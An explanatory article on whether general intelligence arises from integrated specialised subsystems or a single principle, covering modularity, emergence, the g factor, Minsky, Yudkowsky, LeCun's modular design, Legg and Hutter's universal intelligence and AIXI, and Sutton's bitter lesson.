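# Whether general intelligence emerges from integrated subsystems, and how to tell when an AI system has become general

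## What it means for intelligence to come from integrated parts

General intelligence is the ability of a person, animal or machine to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where it comes from. Some hold that it appears only when many specialised parts work together, while others trace it to one principle of learning or design. Researchers also disagree about what would show that an AI system has gone from having a set of separate skills to having general intelligence.

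Two computer programs might each contain a chess engine, a translator and a route planner. In the first, the user chooses which component to open, and each works exactly as well as it would alone. The second can combine them to answer a question that none of them was built for. For example, a chess player writes to it in Georgian to ask whether it is worth travelling to another city tomorrow to finish an adjourned game. The program translates the letter, takes the board position from it, uses the engine to check whether the player can still win, and looks for a train that arrives before play resumes.

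The engine, the translator and the planner are subsystems, meaning parts that each do a distinct job. The side-by-side program is an example of aggregation, because it collects separate abilities and passes nothing between them. The letter-answering program is an example of integration, because its subsystems exchange results and together do what none of them does alone. People constantly integrate their abilities in this way. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI systems on human abilities, gives the example of understanding a film, which takes hearing, vision and working memory at once.

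An intermediate case is a program with a dispatcher that reads each request, recognises the type of task and hands it to the right specialist. This is still aggregation, since no specialist uses another's results, but from outside it may look like one versatile mind. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does not rule out a general agent that is only such a scheduler, and attributes the intelligence to the complete system. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a society of specialists should cover enough domains, resolve conflicts among its members and transfer structured information across them. A dispatcher could cover enough domains, but resolving conflicts and transferring information require integration.

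General capability is competence across many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not prepared for. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) emphasizes learning, defining general intelligence as a capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain, given enough time and information. This makes transfer relevant, which is the use of something learned on one kind of task to do better on another. If practice at chess made a program better at planning routes, that would be transfer. The letter-answering program need not have this ability, because it can pass results among its parts without learning anything from them.

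### Modules

A module is a subsystem that could be damaged or removed with little effect on how the others function. The evidence for modules in humans comes largely from brain injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes how lesions can leave a person unable to recognise faces or see motion, but otherwise cognitively normal.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book set the terms of the modern debate, had a stricter notion of a module. He listed nine features and gave most weight to encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them the same. Fodor thought perception and language were modular in this sense but reasoning was not. Samuels (2026) explains in *Modularity* that evolutionary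 psychologists extend modules to reasoning and count them in the hundreds or thousands, but only by dropping most of Fodor's conditions. *The Mind is a System of Selected Modules* recommends starting from the loosest everyday sense of the word, an "isolable functional sub-component".

Under the damage-based definition, a system can be both modular and integrated. If we delete the route planner from the letter-answering program, the translator still translates and the engine still plays, but the program can no longer answer the letter.

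### Emergence

That answer is a small example of emergence in the modest sense, in which a whole has a property that none of its parts has alone, though the parts and their relations explain it. An engineer with the wiring diagram could account for every step. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, describes this as the usual view among scientists, who regard a property as emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. He analyses emergence as the failure of aggregativity, the condition in which the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Mass is aggregative, so rearranging a clock's parts or piling them up doesn't change their total mass, but it does stop the clock from telling the time.

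In 1925, the philosopher C. D. Broad described a much stronger kind of emergence, in which the characteristic properties of a whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*). Modern versions of strong emergence usually add new causal powers that the physical parts lack. Integrated subsystems don't require strong emergence, and an engineer's surprise at what a system does isn't evidence for it, since the engineer may not have worked out enough to predict the behavior.

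The modest sense also requires deciding what the parts are, which can be difficult. Wimsatt warned in a later article that a property can look like a mere sum of the parts' properties when a system is divided one way but not when it is divided another, and that evolved systems may need several divisions at once. Brains and trained neural networks do not divide into parts as clearly separate as a chess engine and a translator.

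### Three claims that often travel together

The composition claim is that general intelligence is made of parts. Some form of it is a core assumption of cognitive science, and few people would reject it outright for the human mind. It is harder to know which parts are necessary. *What General Intelligence Requires* points out that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, so a feature of human minds may be an accident of biology. Having two hemispheres looks like such an accident. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites people who lost one hemisphere to epilepsy surgery early in life and developed close-to-normal cognition with the other.

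The connection claim goes further, holding that general intelligence appears only once the parts are connected. Versions of it appear in Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of the mind as a "supersystem" of interdependent parts and in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), which starts from the idea that general intelligence emerges from integration across specialised capacities. One can accept the composition claim but deny the connection claim, as *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) roughly does by treating an "archipelago" of separate experts as sufficient for general intelligence.

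Much of this disagreement depends on what human experts are like. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) contrast a gifted mathematician with "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". The mathematician does more with less, using one idea, the inverse square law, to understand gravity, electrostatics and acoustics by analogy. *Emergence is Overrated* responds that expert performance is surprisingly brittle and may resemble the assemblage more than the gifted mathematician. If so, a large enough assemblage might match human experts without much integration, which would cast doubt on the connection claim.

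The hindsight claim is that observers can recognise general intelligence only after it has arrived. This concerns what people can know, and the other claims could be true without it. A similar idea in AI research is that larger models gain abilities nobody could have forecast from smaller ones. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Later work found that some such jumps look gradual under a measure that gives partial credit, though other researchers doubt how widely that holds. Even a real jump would not prove the hindsight claim, because an ability that nobody forecast can still show up in a test on the day the model is finished.

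### The single-principle view

According to the single-principle view, general intelligence rests on one principle of learning or design, and any parts of a mind are products of that principle or details of how it runs. Universal intelligence, a formal account of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, is the standard attempt to define general intelligence in a single formula.

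The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one learning rule could produce many parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a single image-recognition network on both faces and objects, and the network split by itself into two subnetworks, one for faces and one for objects. Samuels describes a similar position about children, in which newborns have perceptual systems and a few general learning mechanisms, and experience builds the rest. So finding specialised parts in a finished mind does not refute the single-principle view, because the principle may have produced them.

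### Correlation and the general factor

Psychologists have their own route to general intelligence, through test scores. The scores below are invented.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape rotation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Ben | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Carla | 60 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Dan | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Eve | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). To calculate it for vocabulary and arithmetic, we multiply each person's distances from the two test averages, measured in tens of points. Ana is 2 above average on vocabulary and 1 above on arithmetic, so her product is 2. The five people's products are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which sum to 8. Perfect agreement between tests with this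 spread would give 10, so the correlation is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

All six pairs of tests in the table correlate positively, from 0.3 for arithmetic and shape rotation to the 0.8 already mentioned. This pattern is called a positive manifold. A person can still do well on one test and badly on another. Ben, for example, is the best of the five at arithmetic but second worst at shape rotation.

When a positive manifold is present, one number per person can summarise much of the variation in test scores. To get it, statisticians find the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variance, which is the total spread of the scores once all tests are on the same scale. Here that combination captures 67% of the variance, compared with 25% if the four tests were uncorrelated. This combination is the general factor, called *g* in human testing. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904, and *The Rise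 and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 40–60% as its typical share of the variance in human test batteries.

The general factor describes a group. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, stress that it does not measure how general any one member is. It cannot be calculated from Ana's row alone. It also depends on who is in the group. Without Eve, the correlation between arithmetic and shape rotation drops from 0.3 to −0.4, although nobody's abilities have changed. A positive manifold does not show what caused it, either. Psychologists have several rival explanations, and integration between subsystems is only one possible cause.

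### Inside and around a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It is made of small units called neurons, which only loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds them up and passes on a result. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer processes the output of earlier layers, and the final layers produce the prediction. Engineers do not normally assign jobs to particular neurons, so researchers look for subsystems inside a model through ablation, which means disabling some neurons or a whole layer and seeing which abilities suffer. A model usually runs within a harness, the software that gives it inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. A model that can only produce text can book a train if its harness has access to a booking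 site.

Some models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes these models as a sign that apparent generality can come from internal specialisation. The routing alone does not show whether the specialised parts also build on one another's results.

### Four questions for any supposedly general system

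An average score is a poor guide to how broad a system's competence is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first gets some credit on every task, while the second fails two completely, so the first looks more general. When the items are sorted by difficulty, the second looks more general. It does consistently well on easy items and much worse on hard ones, whereas the first misses every item in one subject, whatever its difficulty. They define a fully general agent as one that covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty, so judging generality requires a sound measure of difficulty. Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality to replace an earlier division into narrow and general.

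Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes systems that solve specific tasks from systems that can solve problems they have never faced before, and argues that the two need different tests. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, imagine an engineer who tunes a robot for handball and badminton, then finds that it fails at polo. Testing the robot only on handball and badminton would not have exposed this failure. It can be hard to tell whether a task is unfamiliar to a language model, because the model was trained on so much text.

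Cutting the connections between a system's parts, while leaving each part working, tests whether an ability depends on integration. Suppose the three components of the letter-answering program can no longer communicate. If the program still translates, plays and plans as well as before but can no longer answer Georgian letters, that ability depended on integration. If it loses no ability, the tasks in the test didn't require the connections. Removing the translator could also stop the program from answering Georgian letters, but that would show only that it needed a translator.

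Some of the integration may come from outside the system being tested. If a user copies a translated letter into a chess engine and then opens a route planner, the integration happens in the user's head. Hernández-Orallo writes that when the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one could say the real winner was the research team behind it, with the help of a powerful computer. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses the same idea to define a system as narrow if a human has to alter it whenever new circumstances call for new behaviour. By this definition, most of today's large models are narrow despite their range, which many readers will find an odd use of the word. But the definition does make outside help countable, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten.

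## Minsky and Yudkowsky on minds made of interdependent parts

Marvin Minsky, in *The Society of Mind* (1986), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), both argued that general intelligence comes from many specialised parts working together, and tried to identify those parts. Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the human mind as a society of very simple processes. Yudkowsky, then at a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was more interested in how to build a mind and why evolution took so long to produce a general one.

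### Minsky's society of agents

Minsky wanted to explain how intelligence could come from parts that have none. He called the smallest parts agents. AI companies now use the word for programs that carry out whole tasks, but Minsky's agents are closer to single subroutines. An agency is a group of agents connected so that together they can do something none of them can do alone. Whenever an agent seemed to need intelligence of its own, Minsky replaced it with a group of simpler agents, so that his theory would not hide an intelligence inside it, as the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine hid a person.

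Minsky's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder runs the task by switching on three others. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End decides whether it is high enough. Adding a block is still too complicated for one agent, so Add switches on Find, Get and Put. Find uses See to locate a free block. Get moves the hand to the block and grasps it, and Put moves the hand to the top of the tower and lets go.

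Minsky's Builder consists only of switches that turn one another on and off, though from outside it seems to know how to build towers. Minsky shows its agents twice, first as a list and then as a diagram of which agents activate which. Nobody could predict what Builder does from the list alone. He makes the same point with a box that holds a mouse. No single board can keep the mouse in, but each board blocks one direction, and together they block them all. This is emergence in the modest sense, since the arrangement of the boards fully explains why the mouse can't get out.

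The connections also have to handle mistakes and conflicts. Find might choose a block that is already holding up the tower. Wrecker, an agent that knocks towers down and ranks no higher than Builder, may become active while Builder is still adding blocks. The outcome then depends on higher-level agents, such as Play-with-Blocks, which activated them both.

Minsky came to these ideas partly through engineering. In the late 1960s he, Seymour Papert and their students built a robot that could stack blocks using a camera, a mechanical hand and hundreds of small programs. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, reports that no method worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone and also needed information about which objects were likely to be there. At the time, many researchers shared Allen Newell's view that a problem solver should be "a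 single personality", carrying one context from goal to goal.

Minsky's agents are too simple to understand most messages from one another, so they need another way to coordinate, which Minsky (1979) had already proposed in *K-Lines*. A K-line, short for knowledge-line, attaches to the agents that are active when a person solves a problem. Activating the K-line later reactivates those agents, which puts the mind in a state similar to the one it was in when it solved the problem. The book's section on *K-Lines* compares this to repairing a bicycle with red paint on your hands. Every tool you use ends up with a red mark, so next time you can take out the red tools before you start. If you use a different colour for each kind of job, some tools will collect several colours.

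K-lines allow transfer by letting a person reuse an old solution on a new problem. But they only help if the new problem resembles an old one, so they don't explain competence at kinds of task with no precedent. Minsky also noticed that a wrench that didn't fit would get painted too, so he said that real K-lines would need cleverer rules.

Minsky attributed people's ability to solve new problems to the variety of their methods. "The trick is that there is no trick", he writes in *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, near the end of the book. Each method is imperfect, but when one fails, people can usually switch to another. He once guessed that intelligence needs perhaps a hundred fundamentally different mechanisms that "have to interact just right", according to an interview excerpt in *Marvin Minsky Quotations*. Singh found few attempts to implement much of the theory, so it has had little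 direct testing. The block-stacking robot showed that one narrow skill needed many parts, but it did not show that enough parts would produce general intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's supersystem

Yudkowsky describes intelligence as a supersystem, a system of interdependent subsystems. Many of these subsystems are specialised for jobs inside the mind, such as forming memories, rather than for outside tasks like making tools. He compares them to the heart, which makes chasing prey possible by supplying the rest of the body with oxygen, but is not specialised for the chase. Losing the heart stops the whole body from functioning, rather than just making a person slightly worse at hunting.

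If a mind loses a part, Minsky expects other agencies to take over, while Yudkowsky's heart analogy implies that the whole system fails. Brain injuries provide evidence for both. People who can no longer recognise faces can otherwise think normally, so the part they have lost is not vital in the way a heart is. Yudkowsky accepts that some subsystems serve mainly one talent, but he claims that others serve nearly all of them, so a list matching one subsystem to each skill could not describe a general mind.

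He divides such a mind into five levels, each of which depends on the one below.

| Level | What it contains | What it supplies to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data, or neurons in a human | The machinery that runs the senses |
| Sensory modalities | Senses such as sight and hearing, which can also work in reverse to create mental images | Experiences to learn from and a workspace for images |
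| Concepts | Reusable patterns learned from similar experiences, such as "red" | Building blocks for thoughts |
| Thoughts | One-off combinations of concepts, such as the meaning of a sentence | Steps in a line of reasoning |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design | Nothing, as this is the top level |

To show how the levels work together, Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. A triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so he imagined a pyramid. The sharp edges of a glass pyramid could cut someone, so he then imagined them rounded. He estimates that this took less than a second. The visual modality held the image, where the conflicts appeared. The concepts "triangular" and "light bulb" supplied its content, and combining them was a thought. Working out how to manufacture the bulb would be deliberation. He offers this as an illustration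 rather than as evidence, since people have little access to how their own minds work.

Leaving out a level of organization can make an easy problem look impossible. A computer adds two 32-bit numbers by applying simple rules to their bits. Engineers who didn't know about bits might try to store every sum as a separate fact. Each number can take 2³² values, so they would have to store 2⁶⁴ sums, or about 18 billion billion. Yudkowsky thought that much of AI had made a similar mistake by storing facts as links between words, without the senses and learned concepts that give words their meaning in a human mind.

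### Why general intelligence might come late

Evolution cannot plan ahead, so a new feature spreads only if it is useful immediately. A feature that depends on several others therefore cannot spread until those others are common. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary eye whose five parts each depend on a separate gene. If each gene is present in 20% of the population, the chance that one individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A further improvement that required a complete eye would almost never be useful.

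Eyes could evolve because they were useful at every stage, perhaps beginning with a light-sensitive spot on the skin. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to minds. Senses must have helped animals survive long before they helped form concepts. Our ancestors accumulated complex systems that were useful for other reasons but not generally intelligent. Once they had all of these systems, evolution could "stumble across" general intelligence with relatively little new machinery.

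This argument explains the late arrival of general intelligence by its dependence on many other things, but it assumes that dependence without establishing it. Evolution must produce any prerequisites first, but this doesn't tell us how many there are. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that prefrontal capacity grew about sixfold relative to other primates between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Someone who thinks that intelligence rests on one learning principle could read this as the same principle running on a larger brain. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his paper gives no specific account of how the human line evolved, so it cannot settle the matter by identifying which subsystem came last.

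### Physics envy and the right supersystem

Yudkowsky calls the search for one simple process that explains all of intelligence "physics envy". Physicists have explained many phenomena with a few laws, and he thinks AI researchers wrongly expected to do the same. He lists logic, parallel processing and randomness among the features that people had promoted as the key to intelligence. Someone can know that a bicycle is made of atoms without knowing how to build one. Minsky had similar doubts, and expected that psychology would need hundreds of small theories, whereas physics needs perhaps a dozen principles.

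Yudkowsky argues that the harm was practical as well as theoretical. If each project tests a rival theory of intelligence, researchers discard its methods when it fails to produce a mind. His example is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. Its results were impressive, if controversial, but later projects reused little of its design.

Yudkowsky did not want "supersystem" to become the next supposed key to intelligence. He argued that humans are intelligent because they are a particular supersystem with the right parts doing the right things, and that adding complexity for its own sake is "worse than useless". A car engine also has interdependent parts, but it will never learn to play chess. Interdependence among an AI system's parts is therefore weak evidence that the system is general. Requiring the right parts also makes his theory harder to test,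 because he doesn't list them all. If a project with all five levels failed, he could say that it had the wrong versions of them.

### A weak mind before a strong one

Engineers can plan several parts at once, which evolution cannot do. Yudkowsky therefore expected a successful AI project to begin with crude versions of all the necessary subsystems, already connected. This "complete but imbecilic mind" could use its intelligence, however slight, to help build the rest. It would be general before any of its parts worked well, whereas a human child inherits senses that were highly developed before general intelligence existed.

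An observer who waited for high scores would then notice the transition too late. The first general system might lose to a specialised program on every test, as a chess beginner would lose to Deep Blue. Even weak performance across many unfamiliar kinds of task would be better evidence, together with signs that the subsystems were using one another's results. In the evolutionary case, the individual abilities would already be strong and might barely change when the last piece arrived. Only tasks that required several abilities together would reveal the difference. Either way, someone with the right test could detect general intelligence when it appeared, so the hindsight claim doesn't follow from Yudkowsky's account.

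Yudkowsky proposed some rough stages of AI. A tool-level AI does what its programmers specify, or learns within one domain. A prehuman AI has connected subsystems and some mind-like behaviour. He suggests that a general kitchen robot might count as a prehuman chef, while a toaster oven would not. An infrahuman AI has the same basic character as human intelligence but is much weaker, and his test for it is whether people who talk to the system recognise a mind. This test looks too easy, because in the 1960s people attributed understanding to ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly rephrased their statements as questions.

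### Language models as a test of the argument

AI gained broad competence by a different route. Language models learned to translate, write programs and answer questions about law by predicting text, without anyone designing separate subsystems for grammar, arithmetic or reasoning. They even learned three-digit addition this way, with neither a built-in adder nor a table of every sum. Companies now also train models by rewarding helpful answers and correct solutions, but this doesn't involve building those subsystems by hand either.

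This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's advice on how to build a mind. In 2002 he described neural networks as "generically intelligent", meaning that people could train them on many different problems, but insisted this was not general intelligence. The distinction still makes sense, but a generic method went much further than he expected. His view of the senses has also fared badly. He thought that a program with nothing but links between words had no raw material, and he cited the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had compared its position to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Yet early large language models became competent across many subjects from text alone. How much those models understood is still debatable. The text came from people with senses, so it may have carried much of what the models lacked.

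The strongest reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that training may build the parts itself. Evolution is also a simple process, and in his account it produced the human supersystem without a plan. There is no obvious reason why a simple training objective could not do something similar. The image-recognition network that developed separate subnetworks for faces and objects is a small example, and researchers have found specialised parts inside language models as well. If this reply is right, a general system can be built from a single principle, as advocates of that approach claimed, and may still contain the interdependent parts Yudkowsky described.

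The reply supports the composition claim more than the connection claim. Almost any large network will contain some parts with distinct functions. To support the connection claim, researchers would have to cut the connections and find that general capability disappears while the separate skills remain. Otherwise his defenders could describe any successful network as a supersystem after the fact.

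A trained neural network also falls between an evolved mind and a designed one. Like evolution, training makes small changes that help immediately, so a component usually has to improve predictions before other components can build on it. But the network's layers are connected from the start, as in Yudkowsky's primitive AI, and the components develop within that structure. Researchers can save copies of the network throughout training and test each one, giving them a record of the transition that they lack for extinct hominids.

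Minsky (1991), in *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, argued for combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols. That advice has held up better. A language model connected to a calculator or code interpreter is such a combination. However, one trained network does most of the coordinating, which Minsky had divided among many small agents.

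### LeCun's modular design

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still wants engineers to decide on the main parts. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), written while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he proposed a design with six. He calls them modules, although most of them would be of little use without the others:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
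- The world model predicts what would happen after a given action.
- The cost module scores how bad a predicted outcome would be.
- Short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- The actor proposes actions.
- The configurator adjusts the other five for the task at hand.

Suppose a robot built to LeCun's design has to move a cup. The perception module locates the cup, and the actor proposes a series of movements. The world model predicts the result, and the cost module scores that result. The actor then changes the plan to lower the score before the robot moves. Engineers decide what each part does, but most of the knowledge in the parts comes from training. LeCun's design therefore lies between Yudkowsky's early proposal and a single network that has to develop its own parts.

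Meta tested some of these ideas in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then trained a version for planning on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. That version used robot arms to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that were absent from its training data. It predicted the results of several possible actions and chose the one whose result came closest to a picture of the goal. This comparison served as the cost module, and the system had no configurator. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to develop world models. The company raised about $1 billion in early 2026.

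In the robot experiments, separately trained perception and prediction worked together on a physical task in an unfamiliar room. This doesn't show that the full design would produce general intelligence, since language models without such a design had already acquired much broader abilities than moving objects around a table.

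## Universal intelligence as a single principle

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as a definition that would apply equally to people, flies and computer programs. It is the most exact form of the single-principle view, and its formula has no terms for senses, memory or language. Yudkowsky had already objected to the search for a single essence of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter were trying to define general intelligence, not explain how to build it.

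### The formula

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent eventually learns this and changes its guess. Chess fits the same framework, with a reward for winning.

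Legg and Hutter then had to combine an agent's results in infinitely many environments into one number. They couldn't weight them all equally, so they gave simpler environments more weight. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Examiners expect 10 as the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers, then 58.

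The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, treated purely as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
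- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of description.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

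Suppose there are only three environments, with description lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist gets a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the others, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total (Υ) | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

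The generalist narrowly beats this specialist, but real specialists usually do much worse. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess, which has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with some very simple learners. One keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the action that has worked best. It scores higher than Deep Blue because many environments contain patterns it can exploit. But it can't learn to alternate between two actions, because it doesn't remember its own last move. A version with a longer memory can learn this, but it still fails on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down afterwards gives a much larger one. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb. Each improvement raises the score by adding a capacity,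 first memory and then planning, so agents may well acquire parts as they rise on this single scale.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It begins with every possible program as a hypothesis about its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else. It then considers every plan from that point on, averages each plan's future reward over the remaining programs, and takes the first step of the best one.

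In the three-environment case, AIXI would start by treating the first environment as twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. If its first observation ruled out the first environment, the other two would have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose one action earns 0.6 in the second environment and nothing in the third, for an average of 0.4, while another earns 0.5 in both. AIXI would choose the safer action, even though the other earns more in the more likely environment.

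No computer can run AIXI exactly. To find the shortest program that fits AIXI's observations, a computer would need to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer could keep improving its estimate but would never know how close it was. Even without this obstacle, considering every possible future would take far too long. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" to the problem of AI, but describes it as more a theory than an algorithm.

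*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also points out that AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth, so a specialised driving system would beat it on our roads, though AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving. AIXI can start without such knowledge because it has unlimited computation. A real brain or computer can't consider every program, and may need shortcuts suited to particular jobs. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for a definition, but it omits limited computation, the constraint most likely to make a real mind specialise.

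### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so universal intelligence needs a reference machine, a computer that can run any program, to measure lengths. A different reference machine might describe the third environment in one bit and the first in three. If we swap those lengths in the table, the specialist's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and the generalist's stays at 0.525, even though neither agent has changed.

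The choice of machine matters little in most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but it can substantially change a universal intelligence score. Any universal machine can imitate another with the help of a translation program, so the two complexity measurements differ by at most the length of that program. A few bits hardly matter when describing a large file. In the intelligence score, however, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and two bits were enough to cut the specialist's score to a quarter. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents if researchers used simple reference machines.

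Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's universal intelligence score depends heavily on the reference machine used to measure it. For any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as you like. AIXI can score close to the minimum if its own reference machine differs from the one used to measure it.

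The proof uses a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that keeps AIXI following some routine. The prior gives high probability to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the routine but never gives reward again once AIXI departs from it. Following the routine never produces evidence against this environment, so AIXI keeps to the routine as long as it expects some reward from doing so. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than it would by tossing a coin, even if departing wouldn't actually end the rewards.

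Leike and Hutter regarded such reference machines as unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory way to define a natural one. Researchers could require a short translation to and from an ordinary machine, but they would first have to choose the ordinary machine. A preference for simplicity therefore can't determine the ranking by itself, though sensible choices of machine might still produce broadly similar rankings. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition.

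The generalist in the table was unaffected by the exchange because it did equally well in every environment. No agent can do that across all computable environments, since some give full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards), makes a more practical case for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly made short-term gains by building their own knowledge into their programs, but that progress then stalled and more general methods that used more computation overtook those programs.

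His examples come from several fields. Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers.

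Deep Blue is narrow by Legg and Hutter's measure, but it is one of Sutton's main examples of a general method succeeding. Both can be true because a program that works on only one problem can use a method, search, that works on many. The success of general methods therefore doesn't by itself show that they produce general systems.

Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. His conclusion allows for parts that learning produces. It counts against the hand-chosen parts in LeCun's design, though less than it would if engineers also supplied the knowledge inside them. Even Sutton's own examples include some hand design. Many image-recognition networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture, because engineers know that an object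 can appear anywhere in it.

### Reward as the only goal

Sutton and three colleagues later hypothesised, in *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. The older reward hypothesis holds that rewards can represent any goal. The newer hypothesis adds that pursuing one such goal in a complex world could produce perception, memory, language and other abilities without a separate goal for each.

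The first example is a squirrel trying to avoid hunger. It needs perception to identify good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose hiding places, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to mislead thieves.

This hypothesis offers an explanation of how abilities become integrated. Researchers who train each ability for its own purpose still have to work out how to combine them. Silver and colleagues argue that a single goal avoids this problem because the abilities develop together to serve it. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and found it very hard to combine them. AlphaZero learned them as one skill, including how local battles affect the whole board.

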